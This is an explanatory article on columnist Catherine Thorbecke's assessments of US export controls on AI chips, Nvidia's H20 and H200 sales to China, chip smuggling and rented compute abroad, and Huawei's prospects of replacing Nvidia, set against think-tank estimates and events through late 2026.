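# Catherine Thorbecke on US–China chip competition, export controls and Nvidia

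## Who Catherine Thorbecke is and which chips the dispute is about

Catherine Thorbecke covers technology in Asia as a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, Bloomberg's commentary section. Roush (2024) announced her appointment to the Tokyo post that June in *Bloomberg Opinion hires Thorbecke to cover Asia tech*. She came from CNN Business, where she wrote about how technology affects society and culture. Before that she spent more than six years at ABC News, and by the end ran its digital coverage of business and technology. Other outlets reprint her columns, among them the Taipei Times, Jewish World Review, the Indian broadcaster NDTV and the Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. A reprint can carry a later date than the original, and even a few days can matter when judging what she knew, because US chip policy has at times changed within weeks. The Taipei Times, for instance, ran her column on Nvidia's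 H20 chip on 21 April 2025, days after the events it covers.

Her columns on the chip contest concern US export controls, which ban certain sales of technology abroad or require a government licence for them. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips at issue but leaves the manufacturing to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC is China's largest. The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips is the Ascend line from the electronics company Huawei.

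### What AI chips do and how Washington limits their sale

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by repeatedly adjusting them using large amounts of data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

Training a leading model takes far more arithmetic than one chip can supply. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule, which it later withdrew, covering certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips, working together without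 any loss, would need about four months. Inference takes less work per request, but a popular service also needs many chips because it handles many requests at once.

The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them (the interconnect) matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, sums up the thinking behind the first controls as an equation in which performance equals quality times quantity. The total processing power available for training and running models is usually called compute.

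The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They extend to chips made abroad with US equipment, so Washington can restrict a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Exporters may apply for a licence to sell a controlled chip, but the Bureau has generally applied a "presumption of denial" to applications to sell the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers, meaning that it refuses most of them.

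Performance thresholds determine which chips fall under the controls. The 2022 rules combined a limit on interconnect speed with a limit of 4,800 on "total processing performance", a score based on the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. The company responded with two versions for China, the A800 and H800, cutting interconnect speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. This made them legal to sell, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

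The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it rewrote the test. Analysts at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explain that the Bureau dropped the interconnect limit and added "performance density", which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density is a rough measure of how advanced a chip's design and manufacture are. The Bureau described it as a way to "preempt future workarounds", such as buying weaker chips in greater numbers.

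Under the 2023 test, a chip for data centres needs a full licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. For chips in a middle band below those thresholds, the exporter only has to notify the Bureau before shipping to China. For example, a chip with a score of 2,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and is not controlled. If its area is 500 square millimetres, the density is 4 and the exporter must give notice. At 300 square millimetres, the density is 6.7 and the chip needs a full licence. A company designing chips for the Chinese market therefore has to limit speed, density or both.

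### How Nvidia designed the H20

Nvidia developed the H20 in response to the 2023 thresholds, announced it that November and sold it throughout 2024. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a modified H100 with fewer processing cores. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, said on *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 episode of the Chinese-technology podcast ChinaTalk, that the H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing power. But the thresholds did not cover memory, and Nvidia did not limit the H20's memory.

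High-bandwidth memory is fast memory packaged together with the processor, and only three companies were making it at the time: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The H20 carries six units of it against the H100's five, and can move four terabytes of data a second. That helps a good deal with inference, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over as it produces an answer. (High-bandwidth memory has since become a subject of controls in its own right. The US restricted sales of it to China in December 2024, and its supply limits how many AI chips Chinese companies can make.)

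The resulting chip was poor for training but very good for inference, so assessments of it depend on the intended use. President Trump called it "obsolete" in August 2025. Heim disagreed, arguing that the H20 had become more useful since its launch because newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and so do much more of their computing during inference. The H20 is largely consistent with the controls if their only purpose is to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, but not if they are also meant to limit how widely China can use AI.

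Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion, about a tenth of its revenue, for the quarter that ended in April 2025, and said it had designed the chip primarily for China.

The later dispute repeatedly involves two stronger products, the H200 and Blackwell. The H200 is from the same generation as the H20 but, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, has more than six times its processing power. Blackwell is the next generation.

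### US and Chinese decisions, 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: The US announced its first broad controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's use of such technology in weapons, military planning and human rights abuses.
- 9 April 2025: The government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The stated reason, according to Nvidia's filing to investors, was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.
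- 14 July 2025: Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licences after all, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- August 2025: The Trump administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- July to September 2025: China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20, and Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.
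- December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% share. A rule of 15 January 2026 put the decision into effect, though China has itself limited imports of the chip, as CSIS's *Export Controls* notes.
- 16 November 2026: The Bureau filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

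The 15% arrangement began as a bargain between Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and then its chief executive. Trump says he asked for 20% and Huang talked him down. Huang resigned in November 2026, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

On 27 August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% of the company's China sales under the deal but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). "If nothing shows up, I've got licenses," she told Bloomberg, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. A few Chinese customers had received licences, but Fortune reported that Nvidia's results for the quarter included no H20 revenue from China, so there was nothing yet to share.

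Nvidia also warned that a demand for a share of revenue could expose it to lawsuits. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the controls, forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the different approach the administration took for the H200. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review before going on to China, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when they enter the United States. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres and for most other domestic uses, so it may fall almost entirely on chips bound for export.

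Whether this solves the legal problem is debatable. Opponents can argue that the tariff is effectively a licence fee, and that the president's power to "adjust the imports" of a product does not cover taxing goods imported only to be re-exported. Defenders can reply that the tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and that Nvidia could avoid it by manufacturing there. As of March 2026, no court appeared to have interpreted the ban on fees.

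The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also added a second set of thresholds above the existing ones. The new set has a performance ceiling of 21,000, more than four times the score at which any data-centre chip needs a full licence. Unlike the existing thresholds, it also limits memory bandwidth, to 6,500 gigabytes a second.

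Chips below both ceilings still need a licence, but the Bureau considers each application on its merits instead of refusing by default. The exporter must certify, among other things, that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

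Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*, observed in the ChinaTalk discussion that both camps want the United States to lead in AI. They disagree on whether it should withhold chips from Chinese companies or keep those companies dependent on American chips. In her columns, Thorbecke takes a position on three questions that bear on that choice: whether the controls work, whether China can do without Nvidia, and what the race is for.

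## Her verdict on whether the export controls work

Thorbecke thinks the controls have slowed China despite their gaps. In her April 2025 column on the new licence requirement for the H20, she wrote that the restrictions "have been porous, but they have no doubt bought time" (Taipei Times version).

DeepSeek's success earlier that year had surprised Western observers, and she took it as a sign that Chinese developers were closer to their American rivals in software than many people had thought. That left hardware as the main American lead. Export controls protect that lead, but in her account they depend on help from allies and matter only while China lacks good chips of its own.

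The allies she had in mind were the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that chip factories depend on. If the US alone restricted such equipment, Chinese foundries could buy much of it elsewhere. The US had persuaded both governments to join in, but Thorbecke thought Trump's tariffs and "America First" rhetoric now gave them little reason to keep helping.

She cited analyses that put China's Huawei and SMIC a couple of years away from usable alternatives, though still far behind Nvidia's best. The period in which controls could have any effect was therefore "closing fast". Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) quotes a later, slightly longer estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei did not plan to make a chip matching the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

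### How much her evidence proves

Her best evidence comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who had told an interviewer that his company's biggest barrier was access to high-end chips, not money. This matters because critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek as proof that they failed. The remark shows that chip supply held back one strong company, but not how much more DeepSeek would have done with better chips or whether its competitors felt the shortage as badly.

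She also pointed to reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had stockpiled H20s in the first three months of 2025, expecting a ban. Nvidia's large H20 sales in the quarter to April fit those reports. The orders suggest that large buyers preferred even a weakened Nvidia chip to what Huawei could supply. But they don't clearly show that the controls work, since the purchases were legal and the stockpiles delayed the effect of the new restriction.

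Neither item shows how much time the US gained from the controls. That would require an estimate of what Chinese companies would have built with unrestricted access, which she did not attempt. "Some time" is well supported, but it is unclear whether that meant months or years.

She repeated the verdict that July in *Huang Is Right About the Real China AI Race* (2025). She argued that, measured by who can amass computing power fastest, the restrictions had slowed China's rise in AI but not stopped it. The column first appeared on 14 July, the day Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, and it still treats the H20 as banned. So she doesn't assess the chip's return, the 15% deal or the H200 decision in either column.

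Thorbecke returned to Jensen Huang's lobbying in *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, November 2026). She wrote that no American had argued harder than Huang for selling AI chips to China, but in her opening she set aside whether he was "wrong or right in what he believed". Her verdict on the controls therefore dates from 2025.

### The cases for tighter controls and for sales

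Supporters of tight controls also think of them as a delay. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes them as a "strategic speed bump", meant to slow China rather than stop it. The paper argues that the delay becomes more valuable over time because AI needs ever more compute and an early advantage in hardware compounds. CNAS does not believe that selling chips to China can keep it dependent, because it expects Beijing to extract foreign suppliers' trade secrets, build up domestic competitors and then push the foreign companies out. It also notes that Xi Jinping backed efforts to replace Nvidia long before the controls.

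CNAS also cites Liang as a sign that the H20 restrictions were working. If CNAS means the interview Thorbecke used, Liang was almost certainly talking about the earlier controls, because she was already citing that interview within days of the H20 restriction.

An analysis from the Asia Society, written after the H200 decision, disputes the claim that the controls have backfired. China had pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, so the controls did not create that ambition, but they did make Chinese companies use worse chips while the AI industry was growing rapidly. One example is Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that cut new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of their previous daily level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. Older chips such as the H200 would relieve that kind of shortage, since serving customers around the world takes many decent chips and few of the very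 best. The analysis recommends better enforcement, above all a way to verify where chips are after export, and supports the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress for that purpose.

Nvidia argues that the controls protect its competitors. In May 2025 Huang called them "a failure", and Fortune (2025) reported that the company's market share had fallen from 95% to 50% since Joe Biden took office. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports his view that sales make Chinese customers dependent on American technology, while bans force Chinese chipmakers to innovate and leave them stronger abroad. He accepts some limits for national security. He repeated his argument to Congress on 1 December 2026. By then Nvidia had reinstated him as chief executive at Trump's behest, 11 days after announcing his resignation.

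The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, adds an argument about software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's chips use a different one. Switching is slow and expensive, so developers who have left CUDA may never return. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* therefore supports the sales but opposes the government's 25% share, arguing that Nvidia should spend the money on research.

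Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the related point that the scarcer American chips become in China, the more profitable it is to invest in developing Chinese ones. It also warns that buyers in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, where Huawei's phones and other devices are already in use, may prefer to get everything from Huawei if its chips come close to Nvidia's. It recommends selling China highly capable chips but withholding the best.

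The camps also disagree about how much computing capacity China has. ITIF thinks it has a surplus, with about a quarter of the world's total, while the Asia Society analysis describes critical shortages. Both could be right if much of the spare capacity runs on chips that AI companies would rather not use. Chinese companies have gone to great lengths to get access to Nvidia's chips abroad, which suggests that good chips are in short supply.

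Thorbecke shares premises with both camps. She agrees with CNAS and the Asia Society analysis that compute is a real American advantage and that the controls have slowed China. According to the Asia Society analysis, better enforcement should preserve that advantage until American technology has spread through world markets. But Thorbecke expected Chinese chips to make the controls matter less within a few years, and she did not call for tightening them in either of her 2025 columns.

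She agrees with Nvidia and ITIF that American pressure feeds China's drive for self-reliance. In her July column, as reprinted by the Taipei Times (2025), she gave the example of chip-design software. Washington restricted exports of it and lifted the restriction within about a month, which in her view only strengthened Beijing's wish to do without American technology. Like ITIF, she also wrote that most big Chinese technology companies still preferred Nvidia because they had spent years building on its software system. But she did not conclude that selling more chips would serve American interests, and she called Huang's assurance that China's military would not rely on them "optimistic thinking".

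The controls may slow China now and strengthen Huawei later. The disagreement is over which effect is larger, and whether renewed sales could still reverse the second. The research firm Rhodium Group doubts that they could. Rhodium's *Back to the Future* accepts that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" the push for self-reliance, but finds that the hope of keeping China hooked on American technology conflicts with Beijing's plans. If Rhodium is right, ending the controls would stop slowing China without restoring its dependence on American technology. That is a stronger argument for keeping them than any Thorbecke made.

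### Chips as trade concessions

In much of the April column, Thorbecke objected to mixing security policy with tariffs. She feared that the H20 would become "the ultimate tariff-related bargaining point" and thought the White House might still reverse the restriction to get a deal. She argued that the chip controls were older than the trade war and served a different purpose, so "blurring the lines risks losing both".

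The reversal came three months later. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that Washington had offered the H20 licences as part of its trade truce with Beijing, and that the 15% share was an extra chance to raise revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) expressed less concern about the chips than about the precedent. When Trump approved the H200 that December, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) raised the question of how far he would go to steady relations with Xi.

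So her forecast was good, though trade was not the only motive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the H20 decision with a version of Nvidia's argument. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025), he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, answered in January 2026 that this could not work, because China would build its own chip industry regardless and American chips would only help it in the meantime.

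She was less accurate about what Beijing wanted. In April she wrote that it "desperately wants" access to AI chips. By August 2025 Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported. They later restricted the H200 too. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government cared more about building up domestic suppliers, so access to Nvidia's products was a weaker concession than she had supposed.

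### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Restricted chips have reached Chinese users in two ways, and the word "porous" covers both. Some people have smuggled chips into China, which is a crime. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres abroad over the internet, which was generally legal until November 2026.

The largest estimate of smuggling comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is roughly a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

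The total is based on the firm's own data, but part of the evidence is public. Chinese customs officials record where a server was made, while Taiwanese officials record where it goes next. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in the Chinese figures, which show 75 times as much of this trade as the Taiwanese figures. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, far too much for ordinary servers, and a value of at least $11 billion for 2026.

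Average prices cannot identify a particular chip or prove that a shipment lacked a licence. Investigators who trace individual shipments have found much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit trade, documented 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The SemiAnalysis figure for 2026 alone is about 800 times larger. Some gap is expected because smugglers hide what they do, but a gap this wide leaves the true scale uncertain.

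Prosecutors allege smuggling on a scale closer to the SemiAnalysis estimate. In March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* puts the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. The men allegedly sent servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to get past audits. The authorities arrested three more people that month over an order of 750 servers worth about $170 million. Although these are only charges, they are hard to reconcile with Huang's 2025 statement, quoted by CyberScoop, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

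The legal route may have mattered more for training leading models. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Much of the region's data-centre growth took place in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reports that Johor's data-centre capacity, including planned sites, rose from 10 megawatts in early 2021 to more than 1,500 by 2024.

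In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew hard drives of data to Malaysia instead of sending it over the internet, planning to train models there and take them home. Malaysia's government was checking the reports that June, according to Fortune (2025).

Opponents of the controls cite strong Chinese models as proof that China can do without the best American chips, but some of those models were apparently trained on such chips. Supporters cannot claim that the controls kept those chips out of Chinese companies' reach. They can fairly claim that the companies had to work in other countries, on machines they did not own and that Washington could later cut off. That was a real obstacle, though probably a smaller one than Thorbecke's April column implied. Her view that leaky controls still bought time fits this evidence better than either side's account does.

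Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how hard the two routes can be to tell apart. Such a company may legally buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese customers, but it may not send them on to China. Since 2023, buyers abroad with a Chinese parent company have also needed a licence. Ownership therefore matters, and C4ADS lists Megaspeed as an example of an opaque corporate structure. Blakeley recounts in *Sex, Spies and Semiconductors* (2026) that US intelligence services tracked one of Megaspeed's senior executives on suspicion of subverting the controls, though the subversion remains an allegation.

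The November 2026 rule restricts overseas data centres and is meant to counter smuggling, according to PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it requires licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries, and stresses that the US government had knowingly permitted the Malaysian route until then.

Within three weeks of the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Nvidia had also stopped shipping the H200 to China, despite having approval. It is too soon to know whether Chinese companies will find other suppliers. They could look to the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres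 there and use them from abroad, and they believe that re-exports from the US are the largest source of smuggled chips.

Thorbecke's point about allies applies here too, but to different countries. Dutch and Japanese restrictions limit what Chinese factories can make, but to track finished Nvidia chips, Washington needs customs officers and inspectors in places such as Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the US had asked his government to monitor every shipment (Fortune, 2025). Washington can set licence conditions for American chips anywhere without asking the host country, so "ineffective without international cooperation" is too strong as a general rule. However, checking that a data centre in Johor obeys those conditions is much harder without Malaysian help.

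Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls on compute cannot work without drawing in "ever-expanding parts of the digital economy". The spread of the controls from chips to memory and now to rented computing time supports his argument so far, and each extension gives Washington more foreign companies to supervise.

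## Whether China can replace Nvidia with its own chips

Tighter rules on smuggled and rented Nvidia chips matter less if Chinese companies can buy good chips at home. In a September 2025 column, which the Taipei Times reprinted, Thorbecke saw real signs of a move away from Nvidia but questioned whether China could make enough chips to complete it.

One sign of a shift to Chinese chips was the "blowout earnings" of Cambricon, one of the few publicly traded Chinese AI chip designers. Alibaba was reportedly testing new AI hardware, and DeepSeek was reportedly training some models on Huawei's chips. Beijing was also rejecting Nvidia's H20 chip, just after Washington had agreed to let the company sell it again. Thorbecke argued that such a shift speeds itself up, because developers who build on Chinese hardware help its makers expand production and research.

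Thorbecke noted that DeepSeek was still using Nvidia chips for its largest models. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve as Chinese developers run into faults and Huawei fixes them, much the same process that Thorbecke described. So far, Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

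Thorbecke gave several reasons for caution. Cambricon had warned investors that its share price might not reflect the state of the business and that its supply chain remained at risk. China reportedly wanted to triple its output of AI chips in 2026, but advanced factories take time to build and need equipment that US-led controls keep out of China. In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told the People's Daily that the company's chips "lag behind the US by a generation".

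Ren's estimate was about right for 2025. Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, had somewhat less processing power than Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia had already moved on to Blackwell. Jensen Huang later said China was only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which the former US official Chris McGuire disputed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

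### What the production figures measure

Thorbecke compared Chinese companies' expected chip output with Nvidia's past sales. The US government had said that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and analysts expected Cambricon to ship about 143,000. Together, that would be about a third of the 1 million or so chips Nvidia had sold the year before of a single model, the H20. She added that stockpiling might have inflated the H20 figure.

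The US government's estimate of Huawei's output was probably too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times the US government's upper estimate. The government may have counted only what Huawei could make without foreign parts, but many of the Ascends contained processors or memory from abroad. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Huawei and Cambricon together made nearly as many chips as the number of H20s Nvidia had sold.

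Unit counts are also misleading because the chips differ in processing power. Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", so a chip with half the H100's processing power counts as half an H100. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main product for 2026, counts as about 0.5, and Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.8 for the older 910C. The H20 counts as about 0.14, so one 910C is worth five or six H20s by this measure. But the H20's memory is faster, at 4 terabytes a second against the 910C's 3.2.

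If every chip Huawei made in 2025 had been a 910C, its output would compare with the million H20s as follows:

| Huawei's 2025 output as a share of 2024 H20 sales | If Huawei made 200,000 | If Huawei made 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 20% | 80% |
| Processing power | about 110% | about 450% |
| Memory bandwidth | 16% | 64% |

Thorbecke's numbers therefore make Huawei look weaker than it was as a replacement for the H20, at least for training.

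Matching Nvidia's unrestricted products is much harder. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But the average Ascend has about 0.6 times the computing power of an H100, while the average Nvidia chip has nearly four times. Huawei's output would therefore equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

That percentage compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output, most of which Chinese companies cannot legally import. It does not measure Huawei's share of the Chinese market, and it excludes Cambricon and all other Chinese designers. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty goes up to 6%. The estimate is based on the chips' specifications, and Huawei's weaker software probably widens the gap in practice.

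Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's racks, and Huawei plans a system of 8,192 for late 2026. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested. Good performance will depend on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

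### Memory as the main limit on output

Thorbecke's doubts about production concerned factories and their equipment, but according to Epoch AI, the tightest limit for now is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units before the December 2024 restrictions, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The shortage has already changed what Huawei makes. Half of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, about 750,000, are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower and more plentiful memory. Huawei designed this version for the first stage of inference, when a chip does a lot of arithmetic to process the user's request. Generating the answer depends more on memory speed, and Huawei is saving its high-bandwidth memory for a second version suited to that stage.

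Another 430,000 are 910Cs with memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in, and about 80,000 of the newer chips also depend on smuggled memory. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million, or 16%, contain high-bandwidth memory made in China.

Cambricon, Alibaba and other chip designers compete with Huawei for the same small supply of Chinese memory, so some of their growth may come at Huawei's expense. That makes Cambricon's success weaker evidence that China can supply its own chips.

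With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's expected output that year. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide, the figure would rise to about 11%. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

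These forecasts depend on uncertain estimates of future factory capacity. They also exclude chips with slower memory. Huawei could keep making those chips in large numbers, and new ways of running models might make them more useful.

Huawei competes better where memory speed matters most. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the faster version of the Ascend 950, against $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. At those prices, the B300 offers more than three times as much processing power per dollar, but the two are level on memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that mainly runs finished models might find Huawei's chips good value if it could get enough of them.

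### SMIC, TSMC and the Taiwanese parts in Huawei's chips

Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from TSMC, though Thorbecke mentioned neither foundry in her September column. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 purely as a foundry. King's College London's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* explains that this reassured designers, later including Nvidia, that their manufacturer would not compete with them.

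Huawei has to rely mainly on SMIC to make its chips, and SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030.

A designer can make up for lower density by using larger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. The 910C has two processor pieces of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei reduced them to about 400 square millimetres in the Ascend 950, probably because it expected SMIC to produce too many faulty chips at the larger size. The reduction helps explain why the newer chip has less processing power by Epoch AI's measure.

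Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC. The US has barred Huawei from buying advanced chips made with American technology since 2019, but in 2024 a TSMC-made chip was found inside the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC said in its annual report that a foundry has limited information about where its chips end up, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

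A US lawmaker called the affair a "catastrophic failure" of export controls. MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors* took it as a sign that the controls were working as intended, since Huawei evidently could not get what it needed at home. Both have a point, because the controls failed to stop the chips, but Huawei would have had little reason to seek them if SMIC could have made chips of the same quality in the same numbers. Part of the apparent Chinese progress in 2025 therefore came from Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory.

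In *TSMC-Huawei Link Is a Lesson, Not a Failure*, Thorbecke (2024) wrote that TSMC carried "both the greatest hopes and darkest fears" about the American contest with China. The hopes came from better-than-expected production at its Arizona plant, and the fears from the chips that had reached Huawei. In *Apple Has Tariff Lessons for TSMC*, from April 2025, she called Trump's threat of semiconductor tariffs "an ominous warning" for TSMC, which had hoped to gain time by promising to invest another $100 billion in the US.

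### How Beijing responded to a better chip

In her September column, Thorbecke wrote that the biggest test of whether Beijing was "truly over Nvidia" would come if Washington relaxed its controls on more powerful chips. She had Blackwell in mind because Huang had just told investors there was a "real possibility" of selling it in China. She thought Beijing might manage without the H20, but that rejecting Blackwell would be "a tougher pill" for companies trying to keep up with Silicon Valley. She also found it plausible that China was holding out for a better offer.

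Later that month, China barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the ban as evidence that China had advanced far enough to stop depending on American designs. But China might instead have been holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The US never offered China Blackwell chips. In November 2025 Trump said of the most advanced chips, "we will not let anybody have them other than the ...", as quoted in The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*. A month later he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 instead.

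The H200 is only a partial test of Thorbecke's idea. It is far more powerful than the H20 and has about twice the processing power of the Ascend 950. But it counts as about one H100-equivalent, while the average chip Nvidia is making in 2026 counts as nearly four, so Beijing gives up much less by refusing the H200 than it would by refusing Nvidia's current chips.

By May 2026 the US had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

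Beijing then began to let in small numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips. Officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, a tenth of what Washington would let each of them buy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland. They could send the chips to Hong Kong, but the city lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

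By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne. Together they have about two-thirds as much processing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Beijing was therefore willing to forgo a lot of computing power to protect its own chipmakers, more than Thorbecke's column suggested. But by reserving the few imports it allowed for training, it also acknowledged that Chinese chips were not yet good enough for that work.

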